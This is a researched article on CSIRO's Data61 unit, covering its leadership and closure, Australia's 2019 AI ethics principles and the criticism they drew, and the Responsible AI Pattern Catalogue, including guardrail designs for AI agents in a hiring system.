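# CSIRO's Data61: its leaders and its responsible AI research

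## Who has led Data61, and what each leader wanted it to do

Data61 was the digital and data science unit of the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency. CSIRO formed it in 2015 and closed it as a separate unit in 2026, when it merged Data61 with its manufacturing researchers. Hundreds of scientists worked there on machine learning, robotics, cybersecurity and quantum computing, at sites around the country. The software engineers Liming Zhu and Qinghua Lu built up a team there that studied responsible AI.

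Responsible AI means developing and using AI systems to benefit individuals, groups and society while keeping the risk of harm low. Adelaide University defines it in nearly these terms in *Responsible AI Research Centre* and adds that designers must build ethics into a system from the start.

Data61 was formed because the Australian government cut funding to National ICT Australia (NICTA), a research centre for information and communications technology that had operated since 2002. In May 2014 the Abbott government announced that it would stop funding NICTA after June 2016. Long takeover talks with CSIRO followed, then a proposal in April 2015 to combine NICTA with CSIRO's digital group, the Digital Productivity Flagship. According to a history by the CSIRO Staff Association, the agency's staff union, the two bodies confirmed the merger in late August 2015 and carried it out over the next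 twelve months. This is probably why some accounts date Data61 from 2016.

CSIRO's remit is broad enough to allow different views of what Data61 is for. Elanor Huntington, then acting chief executive, told senators that the agency's research is supposed to help Australian industry, serve the wider community and advance national goals (Senate Economics Legislation Committee, *Proof Committee Hansard*, 2026). Data61's first leader, Adrian Turner, wanted it to create new industries. His successor, Jon Whittle, cared more about public benefit and about teaching businesses what AI could do for them. The union wants expertise to stay in Australia whether or not anyone can sell it, an aim that neither man made central to his case.

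### Turner and the new data industries

Turner was an entrepreneur who had spent 18 years in Silicon Valley, first at the electronics company Philips and then at companies of his own. One of these was Mocana, a security firm for smartphones and connected devices, for which he raised more than $40 million. He had also written a book on building Australia's next billion-dollar industries. According to Electronics Online's *CSIRO and NICTA join forces to create new digital research entity* (2015), Turner argued that digital technology and data now underpin much of how people understand and deal with the world. He said the field was growing fast and Data61 could help define the "new economic structures and opportunities" emerging globally. He wanted to combine NICTA's start-up culture with CSIRO's range of scientific disciplines. His previous company, the Borondi Group, had similarly taken new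 technology into farming, mining and transport.

The ministers who announced the merger wanted much the same. Ian Macfarlane, the industry and science minister, praised both organisations for taking Australian technologies to market. Malcolm Turnbull, then communications minister, promised strong economic returns and a larger doctoral programme, with more than 300 technology students at partner universities.

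In February 2018, CSIRO announced that Turner, who had run Data61 for two and a half years, would join its Executive Team ex officio, so that the agency could combine its digital skills with its knowledge of particular sciences and industries (CSIRO, 2018). In August 2019, it announced that he would step down on 12 September (CSIRO, 2019). He was planning a new venture, and CSIRO hoped to work with him on it.

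In its farewell to Turner, CSIRO credited him with a leading data science and engineering group working in spatial intelligence, machine learning, robotics, cyber security and open data, but mentioned no companies or revenue. Donnellan (2020) asked his successor, Whittle, before he started, what Data61 was doing well. Whittle began with its work for government, such as a programme for opening up public data and the 2019 AI ethics framework. He also praised the Engineering and Design program, which could put new ideas into use quickly and which he thought universities lacked. This does not prove Turner wrong, since four years is a short time to grow an industry, but it is weak evidence of commercial success.

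### Whittle, public benefit and a focus on AI

CSIRO (2020) named Whittle as director in May 2020 after a global search, and he started on 27 July. He had been dean of information technology at Monash University in Melbourne. He began his research career in automated theorem proving, when AI was out of fashion, then worked on software engineering at NASA and later on what he called "IT for social good". He told Donnellan that he had become interested in building values and ethics into software by changing how developers work. Zhu and Lu's team later pursued roughly the same programme.

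He said he was proudest of a consortium he had run in Britain, which illustrates what he meant by impact. Around 90 small companies and government organisations designed technology with the people who would use it. The results included products for homeless people, devices to help autistic adults manage social anxiety, and an app that tracked spending to encourage people to trade locally. He said he had learned that involving people in the design can matter as much as the product.

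In *Data61's Whittle marks a change in focus*, Riley, the editorial director of the news site InnovationAUS, saw Whittle as a sharp change from Turner, one that "at face value at least" softened the push for commercial results. Whittle did not entirely accept the contrast. He told Riley that research could have impact in many ways, and that he had spent much of his career building links between researchers and industry. He wanted to add education, saying that company heads heard a lot of hype about AI but did not understand what it was or what it could do for their business.

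Riley also noticed that Turner had been Data61's chief executive officer, whereas Whittle was its director, like the heads of CSIRO's other units, and had no seat on the Executive Team. Riley took this to mean that CSIRO now cared less about data science as a commercial field. That may be right about commerce, though Data61's head had gained the seat only two years earlier. There is little sign that CSIRO lost interest in AI. In 2021 it announced A$100 million over four years for five areas of science and technology, including AI, and the federal budget set aside A$50 million for a national AI centre inside Data61.

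This became the National AI Centre, which guides businesses on adopting AI, and it closely fitted Whittle's wish to educate industry. When he left in 2025, Jen Taylor, CSIRO's executive director of future industries, and Rob Hough, then its mineral resources director, wrote to staff that he had led the creation of the Centre and built Australia's largest responsible AI team, which had helped shape government guidance. Information Age, the magazine that obtained the email, quoted no headcount for the team, and farewell messages tend to be generous. The Centre has since left CSIRO. By June 2026, the Senate committee's witness list placed it with the industry department, with Lee Hickin as its executive director.

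### What the AI focus cost

Under the new strategy, CSIRO planned in 2021 to cut up to 70 jobs at Data61 and disbanded its Trustworthy Systems group, which had developed the seL4 microkernel at NICTA. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which every other program relies on, and a microkernel keeps that core as small as possible so that less can go wrong in it. The group had produced a computer-checked mathematical proof that seL4 was correct. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* reported that defence and aerospace users had adopted seL4, and that the group's staff would either move to AI projects or lose their jobs.

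In defence of the cuts, CSIRO's spokesperson called this kind of verification a mature field with good support outside the agency, and said that Data61 would strengthen its work on cyber security and trustworthy AI. According to the CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO Chief Executive justifies Data 61 job cuts* (2021), Larry Marshall, then chief executive, told a Senate committee that because seL4 was open source, he could not easily see how to build an Australian industry on it or draw a national benefit from it. He said AI was the priority and the money would do more there. On the loss of 70 jobs, he said that CSIRO had recently created about 100 new positions, that some people would retrain, and that headcount would return to about its old level within two years.

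Gernot Heiser, the group's founder and a professor at the University of New South Wales, called it a "sad day for Australian computer science". He wrote that seL4 was the first operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and still the only verified one for RISC-V processors. The research would continue at his university and through a non-profit foundation he and his colleagues had set up a year earlier.

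The two sides hardly differed on whether seL4 would survive. Heiser thought the foundation had secured its future, which tends to support CSIRO's claim that others could carry on the work. They disagreed over whether a national agency should keep paying for a world-leading group once anyone can use its main result for free. Marshall judged this by whether Australia could capture the gain, a view much closer to Turner's than to Whittle's. He also undersold the technology, describing it as good for the security of mobile phones. A country can benefit from a kernel that protects defence systems without owning an industry that sells it, and Marshall did not address this in his evidence.

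### How Data61 ended

The next round of losses followed the end of a temporary funding increase. In its October 2020 budget, the government gave CSIRO a one-off A$454 million to carry it through the pandemic. The agency used part of its extra income to hire staff, including postdoctoral researchers on two- or three-year contracts. The supplement ran out in 2023–24. Guardian Australia's *The mood is ominous at CSIRO* (2025) reported that funding fell by A$92 million the next year, to A$916.5 million.

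Whether this was a cut is disputed. In the Parliament of Australia's *Labor Senators' Additional Comments*, government senators on an inquiry into CSIRO's funding denied that the government had cut anything. They said CSIRO receives close to A$1 billion a year and the government had just added A$233 million. The union's earlier submission to the inquiry, the CSIRO Staff Association's *Funding and Resourcing for the CSIRO* (2026), cited CSIRO's own figures, which showed core funding growing by 1.3 per cent a year over 15 years while inflation averaged 2.7 per cent. Both statements can be true, because governments let a temporary supplement lapse on schedule after the permanent funding had been losing value for years.

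In March 2024, Data61's leaders told staff that a funding shortfall could reduce operations by up to 20 per cent, according to the union. Brookes reported in *CSIRO's Data61 braces for job losses, funding crunch* that the union feared almost 100 jobs could go, and that CSIRO said it had decided nothing. In August the union made public an appeal to Doug Hilton, CSIRO's chief executive since 2023, to reverse the job cuts planned across the agency. He refused, according to the CSIRO Staff Association's *Hilton rejects plea to change course and dump cuts* (2024). That year he also told a Senate estimates hearing, where senators question agencies about their spending, that CSIRO planned no job cuts in the data research team and no further cuts to research capacity in 2024–25.

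By October 2025 the union had counted more than 100 departures from Data61, about a fifth of the unit, and its spokesperson Susan Tonks accused management of "cuts by stealth". A month earlier, CSIRO had told Data61 that it had too many administrators for its reduced number of researchers. When Guardian Australia asked CSIRO how many contracts it had let lapse, a spokesperson replied that research units routinely plan their workforce, and that this "may result in small-scale changes".

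The union later obtained a breakdown by invoking its consultation rights under the enterprise agreement.

| How staff left Data61 | Number |
|---|---|
| Resigned | 59 |
| Fixed term ended without renewal | 42 |
| Retired | 7 |
| Casual staff let go | 10 |
| Sum of the categories | 118 |
| Total that the union states | 120 |

The union does not explain the missing two. In October it said CSIRO had not renewed the contracts of more than 100 researchers, but the breakdown shows 42 such cases, and half of the departures were resignations. Of the 59 people who resigned, 34 were also on fixed terms, so most of those who left had no permanent job. Early-career researchers were the largest group, at 28. Pullenvale in Queensland lost the most people (28), ahead of Eveleigh in Sydney (21) and Clayton in Melbourne (20).

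Outside confirmation of the total is hard to find. The union states that CSIRO admitted to 120 losses in November 2025, hours before an estimates hearing. But the Parliament of Australia's *2025-26 Supplementary Budget estimates* lists the industry portfolio for 10 October and 4 December, not November, so at least the timing is wrong. The figure was public by 18 November, when the CSIRO Staff Association's *Worse than Abbott* (2025) gave it alongside a total of 818 jobs lost across CSIRO, which the union attributed to the agency's evidence at estimates. The Senate inquiry repeated the 120 in April 2026, in Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3*, but credited it to the union. That month, a CSIRO spokesperson declined to confirm the figure to InnovationAUS.

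The union's phrase "shadow cuts" seems a fair description of the effect, because the unit lost about a fifth of its people and did not replace them. The loss was about the size of the saving that staff had heard about in March 2024, though this does not prove that anyone planned each departure. Hilton's assurance about job cuts holds if he meant redundancies, but his assurance about research capacity is much harder to defend. The union names one project that ended because of the staff losses, on flood management in northern Australia.

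Whittle and Marcus Zipper, the director of Manufacturing, both resigned in November 2025 and left their posts on the 14th. Neither gave Information Age a reason. Whittle's former deputy, Aaron Quigley, had moved to the Australian National University the month before. Zhu became acting director of Data61 and Katja Digweed acting director of Manufacturing. Four days later CSIRO announced that it would cut another 300 to 350 research positions. This round affected four units but not Data61.

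Zhu led Data61 for about six months and spent most of that time winding it up. CSIRO began talking to staff about a merger in late November, consulted them formally in March 2026 and told them in April that it would go ahead. The combined Technology Research Unit, or CSIRO Technology, was due to start in May.

CSIRO's proposal for the merger argued that Data61 and Manufacturing had the same difficulty, since both served many other units and industries while trying to do their own research. It said a single unit could set joint targets, take an idea from conception to use, and give government and other outsiders one point of contact. CSIRO did not present the merger as a way to save money. In a newsletter that May, CSIRO (2026) said the decision came from a review that had looked for greater impact, and that the Data61 name would be phased out. The union said the merger "spells an end to the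 Data61 experiment". CSIRO's argument makes sense for robotics, which plainly belongs near advanced manufacturing, but it is weaker for software engineering or AI safety. When CSIRO made this argument, Data61 had just lost a fifth of its staff.

The inquiry recommended that CSIRO keep talking to staff who felt nobody had consulted them. In its August 2026 response, the Australian Government said CSIRO's board and executive were responsible for the agency's budget.

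### Who leads now

In November 2026, CSIRO listed Digweed, the acting head from the manufacturing side, as director of the merged Technology unit. Her deputy is Andrew Jenkin, and the science director is Cheng-Soon Ong. Zhu is one of seven research directors and leads the Software and Computational Systems programme, which he had run for ten years before Whittle left.

Rob Hough, a geoscientist who used to direct CSIRO's mineral resources research, sits above Digweed. He oversees technology and the national research facilities and collections, including telescopes and a marine research vessel. CSIRO's *Executive Director Technology, National Facilities and Collections* (2026) advertised his job on 2 July, with applications closing on 31 July. Hough had already appeared before senators in June as executive director of the same portfolio under its older name, and in November CSIRO's *Chief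 Executive and Executive Team* listed him in the post without "acting" in his title. It is not clear whether the search confirmed him in the job.

The new arrangement may not last. Huntington told senators in June that an extra A$387.4 million in budget money over four years would let CSIRO hold its research workforce steady for three or four years. She also mentioned an upcoming review of the "tech economy" research area. In late July, Hilton would not rule out further cuts, according to the CSIRO Staff Association's *Job security fears flare at CSIRO* (2026).

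### Zhu, Lu and the centre in Adelaide

Zhu has been with Data61 and its predecessor NICTA since 2006. He took his doctorate at the University of New South Wales in 2007 and became a research director when Data61 began. His early work was on software architecture, which is how a system's parts fit together. He helped design a standard way for Australian lenders to exchange data, and later chaired the national standards committee on blockchain. According to CSIRO's *Dr Liming Zhu*, he has published more than 400 papers and has a seat on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report. His 2023 keynote, "Software Engineering as the Linchpin of Responsible AI", reflects his view that a set of principles does little until engineers have methods for designing, checking and running systems that meet them.

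Lu works on the same problem and has written two textbooks on it with Zhu. She leads CSIRO's Software Systems Research Group. In December 2025, while Zhu was running Data61, CSIRO described Lu as an acting research director. According to CSIRO's *Dr Qinghua Lu*, she is also the only Australian among the 40 members of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, where she leads the working group on security, systems and environmental implications.

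Both hold roles in the Responsible AI Research Centre, which opened at the Lot Fourteen precinct in Adelaide in December 2024, while Data61 was losing staff. CSIRO runs it with the University of Adelaide, now Adelaide University, and the South Australian government. The university pledged A$10 million, and CSIRO and the state government pledged A$5 million each, according to a sponsored article, InDaily's *Australian research centre launched to tackle responsible AI* (2024). At the launch, the state politician Susan Close argued that Australia must help develop and guide AI, not just consume what Amazon, Google and Microsoft produce.

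The Centre's director is Javen Qinfeng Shi, an Adelaide specialist in causal AI, which reasons about cause and effect instead of relying on correlation alone. Zhu is in its leadership group. CSIRO announced four themes in *Landmark research centre positions Australia for a safe and responsible AI future* (2024): misinformation, safe AI in the physical world, "diverse AI" that can judge the limits of its own knowledge, and AI that can explain its actions. The "diverse AI" theme has since become AI system evaluation for safety, and Adelaide University lists Lu and the Adelaide statistician Dino Sejdinovic as its leaders.

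## The 2019 AI ethics framework and the case for going beyond principles

Data61 had worked on responsible AI for the government before Zhu and Lu built up their team. In its 2018 budget, the Coalition government set aside about A$30 million for AI ethics frameworks and an AI roadmap, InnovationAus reported. The industry department used some of its funding to commission a discussion paper from Data61, then led by Turner, and released the paper for public comment on 5 April 2019.

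Eight researchers wrote the paper (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) under a steering committee from industry, government and community organisations. They held workshops in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth. Of the 91 attendees, 62 per cent were from industry, 22 per cent from universities and 16 per cent from government, leaving no share for consumer or community groups. The paper does not cover military AI or "general AI" with abilities comparable to a human's across many fields, which the researchers did not expect by 2030.

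The 2019 framework draws mainly on cases. A Houston school district fired teachers based on scores from a proprietary system whose workings the teachers could not examine. Their union sued, and the district settled and stopped using the system. In 2016, an Australian government website published health records with names removed, and researchers identified some of the patients by combining the records with other public information. In 2010, control-room staff misread an automated system's alarms, and a ruptured pipeline in Michigan spilled oil for more than 17 hours.

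The most instructive case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at equal rates. Both used the same data but measured fairness differently. Developers who follow a principle of fairness still have to choose which measure to use.

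Beside eight draft principles, Dawson and colleagues proposed nine tools:

- impact assessments
- internal or external review
- risk assessments
- best practice guidelines
- industry standards, with training and possibly certification
- collaboration between industry and academia
- regular monitoring
- ways to appeal against a decision
- public or specialist consultation

They also sketched a risk matrix. A team rates how likely a harm is and how serious it would be, and the matrix gives a risk level from low to extreme. A low-risk system needs testing and internal monitoring. A high-risk one also needs external review, legal advice and a detailed plan for appeals, and an extreme risk is unacceptable. A system that could cause a critical harm is ruled out even if that harm is rated "unlikely", the second-lowest of five likelihood ratings.

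### What the consultation changed

The department received about 130 submissions and held roundtables. On 7 November 2019 the industry minister, Karen Andrews, launched the final version. It still had eight principles, but the list had changed. The table draws on the Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) and the draft.

| Published principle | What it asks of an AI system or the people behind it | Nearest draft principle |
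|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Benefit individuals, society and the environment | Generates net-benefits |
| Human-centred values | Respect human rights, diversity and personal autonomy | None |
| Fairness | Be inclusive and accessible, and do not discriminate unfairly | Fairness |
| Privacy protection and security | Uphold privacy rights and keep data secure | Privacy protection |
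| Reliability and safety | Work reliably for the intended purpose | Do no harm, in part |
| Transparency and explainability | Let people know when AI significantly affects them or is dealing with them | Transparency and explainability |
| Contestability | Give people a timely way to challenge a significant use or outcome | Contestability |
| Accountability | Make those responsible identifiable, and allow human oversight | Accountability |

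The government dropped the draft's principle of regulatory and legal compliance. Access Now (2019), a digital rights organisation, had asked for this because it considered obeying the law a precondition for discussing ethics. It had also asked the government to put human rights first, and the final version put them second. In explaining human-centred values, the government wrote that AI should "augment, complement and empower human cognitive, social and cultural skills", a phrase that also appears in the European guidelines Access Now had recommended as a model. The department may have consulted the European text independently, but its changes still brought the framework closer to what its critics wanted.

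The published principles came with short explanations, but without the draft's nine tools or risk matrix. The draft's summary had also held people accountable for an algorithm's effects "even if the impacts are unintended". Access Now singled out that phrase for praise, but the final wording omits it.

### Why the principles were voluntary

When the draft came out, Andrews described its principles as a way to "embed our values" in technology, according to iTnews' *Federal govt to create AI ethics guidelines*. At the November launch, she said the government had to work with business as AI spread and that agreement on principles was a big step towards "setting our shared expectations of each other". National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra and Microsoft agreed to try out the principles.

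Dawson and colleagues had given fuller reasons for light regulation. Many of the people they consulted feared that heavy regulation would drive development offshore and hurt small Australian companies more than well-funded multinationals. Much of the AI that Australians use comes from abroad, so Australian rules have limited influence on how developers build it. Guidelines are also easier to revise than rigid policies when a technology is changing quickly, and slow regulation had already held back some potentially life-saving systems. Schleiger and Hajkowicz (2019), in *Artificial intelligence in Australia needs to get ethical*, added that AI that gives people "a fairer go" could be a competitive advantage for the country.

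These are reasonable arguments for starting with principles but weaker ones for stopping there, and the researchers did not use them to argue for stopping. They wrote that "goals alone are not enough", that an ethics framework could not ensure safe AI by itself, and that the principles might form the groundwork for codes or laws. It is also relevant that the fear of over-regulation came up in workshops where most participants were from industry.

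### The critics

Some responses were warm. ATSE, the national academy for technology and engineering, called the discussion paper "an excellent piece of work".

Paul Shetler, who had run the government's Digital Transformation Office, made the bluntest complaint about vagueness when the principles were launched after the consultation. He told InnovationAus that they were "glittering generalities" and a public relations exercise. He said no company will admit that what it does is bad for society, so asking it to be good for society changes nothing. He wanted the government to say specifically what people should do. The trial with four large companies came closest to addressing his criticism, since its stated purpose was to find out whether the principles had practical benefits.

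The complaint about privacy was more technical. Anna Johnston, a former deputy privacy commissioner of New South Wales, made it in a submission written with Nicole Stephensen and Nicole Hunt (Salinger Privacy, 2019). Malcolm Crompton, a former federal privacy commissioner, was among its endorsers. Dawson and colleagues had called the consent process "fundamental to protecting privacy". Johnston and her co-authors replied that this gets the law backwards. Australian privacy law restricts how organisations collect, use and disclose personal information, and consent is only one of several exceptions.

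The mistake matters for machine learning because an AI developer who relied on the discussion paper would not have learned how the law restricts training a model on hospital records. A hospital collects records to treat patients, so using them to train a model is a secondary use, which the law forbids unless an exception applies. Getting consent from everyone in a large dataset is seldom practical, and people can hardly give informed consent to a use that data scientists cannot yet foresee. The most likely legal route is an exception for research, which usually involves an ethics committee.

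The final principles no longer rely on consent. Johnston wrote that the department had replaced one simplistic answer, consent, with another, anonymisation. She overstated this a little, because the government offers anonymisation as an example of good data governance, not as a complete solution. But it is the only privacy technique that the explanation names, and Data61's own case of the 2016 health records had shown how it can fail. The department said it had analysed the submissions and consulted experts, but according to Johnston, it contacted none of the three authors.

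Access Now's main human rights objection was to the first draft principle, that a system's benefits must exceed its costs. By that test, a large enough gain for most people could justify serious harm to a few, whereas human rights law starts from the idea that some harms are never permissible. Access Now also noted that the draft's "do no harm" principle barred only systems *designed* to harm people, although much of the harm from AI is unintended. *Artificial Intelligence*, a submission by the legal scholars Zalnieriute and Gould-Fensom, gave an example from Australia's welfare system. From 2016, the "robodebt" programme estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income. Nobody had designed the programme to do harm, but the method failed for anyone whose pay varied, and it wrongly told many people that their reported income did not match their entitlements. The two scholars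 wrote that human officials also make mistakes, but not on that scale.

The remaining objection concerned enforcement. Roger Clarke, a privacy and technology researcher, criticised the paper for a "failure to face up to the need for regulatory measures". CPRC, a consumer policy research centre, supported an ethics framework but wanted it combined with stronger consumer law. Access Now called ethics guidelines a first step and wanted binding legislation. Dawson and colleagues had already largely conceded the point by describing their framework as one of several tools, which also included laws. The objection therefore applies more to the government, which published the principles without the other tools.

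### How scientists and engineers handled the principles

In early 2021 CSIRO looked at how its own staff dealt with these issues. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 21 scientists and engineers. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. More than half led a team or group. Whittle was a co-author of the paper, which was presented at a software engineering conference in 2022.

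The researchers recruited interviewees through an email call and then through recommendations, and stopped when further interviews produced no new findings. Each interviewee received a summary of the eight principles beforehand. Three interviewers, from machine learning, software engineering and AI ethics, ran the interviews, which had a median length of 37 minutes. The team then sorted the transcripts by principle.

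Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17. Contestability came up in eight and human-centred values in three. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper evidently based on the same interviews, explains that each interviewee first picked the three or four principles most relevant to their work. A low count therefore does not show that interviewees neglected a principle. Someone who forecasts crop yields, for example, may have little reason to pick contestability.

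Lu and colleagues found that teams typically assessed risk once and then forgot about it, which is a poor fit for a system that keeps learning from new data. Teams often treated wellbeing as a worthy project goal rather than something they could check. One interviewee, who worked on forecasting grass yields, said that people "feel good" about a project with environmental benefits. Another described checking a large amount of data by hand to make sure no frame had a person in it. Many wanted to keep monitoring systems after release, but existing practice gave them little guidance.

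The principles also conflicted with each other. One team had chosen a slightly less accurate model because the team could explain its reasoning. Aggregating data protects privacy but can make a model less useful. Developers usually settled such conflicts themselves by following one principle and overriding the other. Lu and colleagues thought the people with a stake in the system should decide instead. Interviewees also disagreed about who is accountable once others start using a system. Some held developers and users equally responsible, while others said developers cannot answer for uses they do not control.

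All 21 interviewees worked for one research agency, and most built models for research projects. Lu and colleagues believed their findings would hold for most AI development teams, but accepted that the interviewees might not represent the whole community. Their claim about most teams seems too strong, because interviews like these can show that a problem exists and how practitioners experience it, but not how common it is in a bank or a software company. The volunteers were also probably more interested in ethics than their colleagues, so practice elsewhere in CSIRO may have been worse. Because the interviewers handed out the principles in advance, the study is better evidence of how ordinary practice compares with the principles than of what happens when a team tries to apply them.

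Research elsewhere offers some support. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51, and also found a distinct lack of practical frameworks. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) is probably not separate confirmation, because it comes from the same group as the 2021 study and arranges its findings under nearly the same four headings, which suggests that it draws on the same interviews.

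### Wrong, or only incomplete?

Zhu and Lu's group concluded that principles alone leave practitioners with little more than truisms. One way to test this is to ask whether an honest company might refuse to follow a principle. No company would argue that its product should not work as intended, so the reliability principle is close to a truism, as is the one on wellbeing. But a company might well refuse to follow the contestability principle, because appeals require paid staff. The Houston teachers would have had a much easier time if their district had accepted this principle. A company can also fail to name who is responsible or to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The group's conclusion is about right for half the list and too harsh on the rest, though even the firmer principles leave a lot open. For instance, the government says that what counts as a "significant impact" depends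 on context.

Very little of this shows that the published principles are wrong. The critics did find errors in the draft, especially the net-benefit test and the account of consent, and the government removed both. Carolyn McKay argued in her submission that criminal justice needs a further principle, legitimacy, but a missing principle doesn't make the published ones wrong.

The stronger criticism is that the principles are incomplete in two ways. Engineers lack methods for turning them into requirements, designs and tests, which Lu and Zhu set out to provide through reusable engineering patterns. The public also has no way to make a company comply, and no engineering method can change that. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues recognised this when they called for professional codes, regulation and ways for users to get redress. When principles conflict, an engineer can measure, for example,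 how much accuracy a team gives up for privacy, but someone else needs the authority to decide whether the trade-off is worth it.

### Standing in 2026

The principles have never been binding, and the government now has newer guidance for industry. In October 2025 it published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which sets out six essential practices that the government describes as an evolution of the eight principles and of a later voluntary standard. Since December 2025 the government's page on the principles has carried a notice to that effect and described their purpose in the past tense.

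The eight principles are still in use inside government. The Department of Finance has mapped its practices for checking government AI to them, and the Australian Government Architecture, a guide to digital policies and standards for agencies, also lists them. In August 2026 the APS Academy's *AI Ethics principles*, a training page for public servants, still presented them as voluntary guidance that staff should consider when making decisions about AI.

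## How the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue works and what it has shown

Zhu and Lu's group tried to close the gap between principles and engineering practice with a catalogue of patterns. In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem. Its author describes the situation it suits, its benefits and its drawbacks, so other engineers can decide whether to use it.

In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argued that ethical problems can start at any stage of an AI system's development, including in parts of the system that contain no AI. Most technical work, they said, had focused on algorithms and on the few principles that suit mathematical treatment, such as privacy and fairness. Suppose a company wants software that ranks job applicants. A data scientist can test the ranking model for bias against women, but the company may still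 treat women unfairly if its web form discards applications that show a career break, or if nobody answers complaints. On this view, responsible AI takes software engineering as well as better algorithms, because responsibility depends on the whole system and the organisation that runs it.

In support, Lu and colleagues listed 40 responsible AI tools from Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon. Most deal with a model's fairness, privacy, security or reliability, or help explain its output. Only two help people contest a decision, one supports accountability, and none is for wellbeing or human-centred values. The list is good evidence that companies had neglected some principles, but it does not measure how often harm begins outside the model.

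### How the group compiled the catalogue

The group searched five academic sources and Google for practical solutions, up to the end of July 2022. They took many of their search terms from the Australian government's eight principles, and they excluded papers that discussed only principles or only algorithms. This left 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners. They counted each company once, so Microsoft's 13 tools were a single item. One researcher screened the papers and another checked a random sample of the decisions.

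The group then generalised from what they had read. For example, several papers described using federated learning to protect privacy, which trains a model across many devices without collecting their data in one place, and this became the "federated learner" pattern. Solutions therefore entered the catalogue because people had proposed or used them, without anyone having to show that they reduced harm. Each entry names known uses, but some come from outside AI. The examples of independent oversight include the American board that investigates air accidents, and the examples of a "building code" for AI include security codes for medical devices and power systems. These precedents make the ideas plausible but do not show that they work for AI.

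*Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the total as 63 patterns. The survey article describes only 55, because it omits several product patterns that serve a single principle, such as a component that measures fairness.

| Group | Patterns | What the patterns cover | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 24 | Rules and oversight for an industry, an organisation or a team | Regulation, ethics committee, diverse team |
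| Process | 17 | How a team specifies, designs, builds, tests and operates a system | Ethical user story, ethical acceptance testing |
| Product | 22 | Components that a team builds into the system or its surroundings | AI mode switcher, ethical black box |

An entry opens with a summary, the pattern's type and its objective. It names the people who would use the pattern, the people it affects, the stage of development and the relevant ethics principles. It then describes the context, the problem, the solution and the good and bad consequences, and lists related patterns and known uses. The consequences are meant to include the remaining risk and any new risk the pattern creates. Lu, Zhu, Whittle and their colleague Xiwei Xu set out the same approach in a textbook, *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems*, which CSIRO dates to 2023.

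### Three patterns in a hiring system

The company that wants to rank job applicants will probably buy the model from a vendor. Its own IT staff will connect the model to the application form, and its recruiters will act on the ranking. If the system rejects good candidates, each party can blame another. A governance pattern called the role-level accountability contract addresses this with a formal document that states what each role is responsible for. The vendor might answer for the model's accuracy, and a named manager for reviewing rejections. Lu and colleagues warn that such contracts may cause stress for employees at every level. The contract also doesn't give the manager a way to tell whether the ranking is fair.

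That calls for a process pattern, the verifiable ethical requirement. "The system must be fair" is impossible to test, so the team replaces it with a requirement that a person or a machine can check, such as "the system must shortlist qualified women and qualified men at rates within five percentage points of each other". The team has to do this early, and it has to decide what "qualified" means. The survey acknowledges that human-centred values are especially hard to express in this form, and it advises revising or removing any requirement that nobody can verify. This gets rid of empty promises, but respect for applicants' dignity could also drop out of the specification because it is hard to measure.

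A system that passes its tests may get worse as the job market changes or as the model learns from new data. The continuous ethical validator, a product pattern, compares live results with the requirement at intervals the team chooses and sends an alert when a preset condition is met, such as a gap of more than five points. The survey lists no drawback for this pattern, but there is an obvious one in hiring. To compare men with women, or one ethnic group with another, the company must hold sensitive information about its applicants, which is in tension with the privacy principle. An alert also changes nothing unless the manager named in the contract has the power to suspend the system.

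The three patterns are more useful together because one provides a test, another covers how to run it, and the contract sets out who must act on the result. The group designed the catalogue with such links in mind.

### Foundation models and agents

When the catalogue was written, most companies used models built for one task. Today the hiring company would more likely build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that supports many applications. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022), an early paper from the group, tied product patterns to the states of a running AI system, so that an architect could see when each pattern takes effect. *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems* (2023), by Lu, Zhu and colleagues, extended the idea to foundation models. A reference architecture is a template that shows which components a system needs and how they fit together.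 The magazine *IEEE Software* chose the published version as its best paper of 2024.

The architecture has three layers. The system layer contains the model and the components users interact with directly. The operation layer monitors and controls the running system, and the supply chain layer covers how an organisation builds or buys the components. The paper also discusses seven design decisions, including whether to send the model's answers straight to the user or have a human or AI verifier check them first. Automatic answers are cheaper, but the paper favours a verifier where accuracy and trustworthiness are critical, as they are in hiring.

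An AI agent makes control harder, because it plans and acts towards a goal with limited supervision. Told to fill a vacancy, an agent might search for candidates, score them and send the rejections. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Generative AI*, reviewed 57 studies and drew up an architecture for such agents. Much of it concerns runtime guardrails, meaning components that check what passes between the model and everything around it. In the hiring system they could work as follows:

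- An input guardrail removes names and addresses before the model reads an application.
- A retrieval guardrail checks the documents that the model looks up, such as past hiring decisions.
- An execution guardrail lets the agent schedule an interview but stops it from sending a rejection.
- An intermediate guardrail checks each step of the plan before the agent continues.
- An output guardrail blocks or edits a score or message that breaks the rules.

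With several layers, one check may catch a mistake that another misses. The architecture also has a recorder that logs the inputs and outputs of every component, including the guardrails, so that investigators can later work out who or what was at fault.

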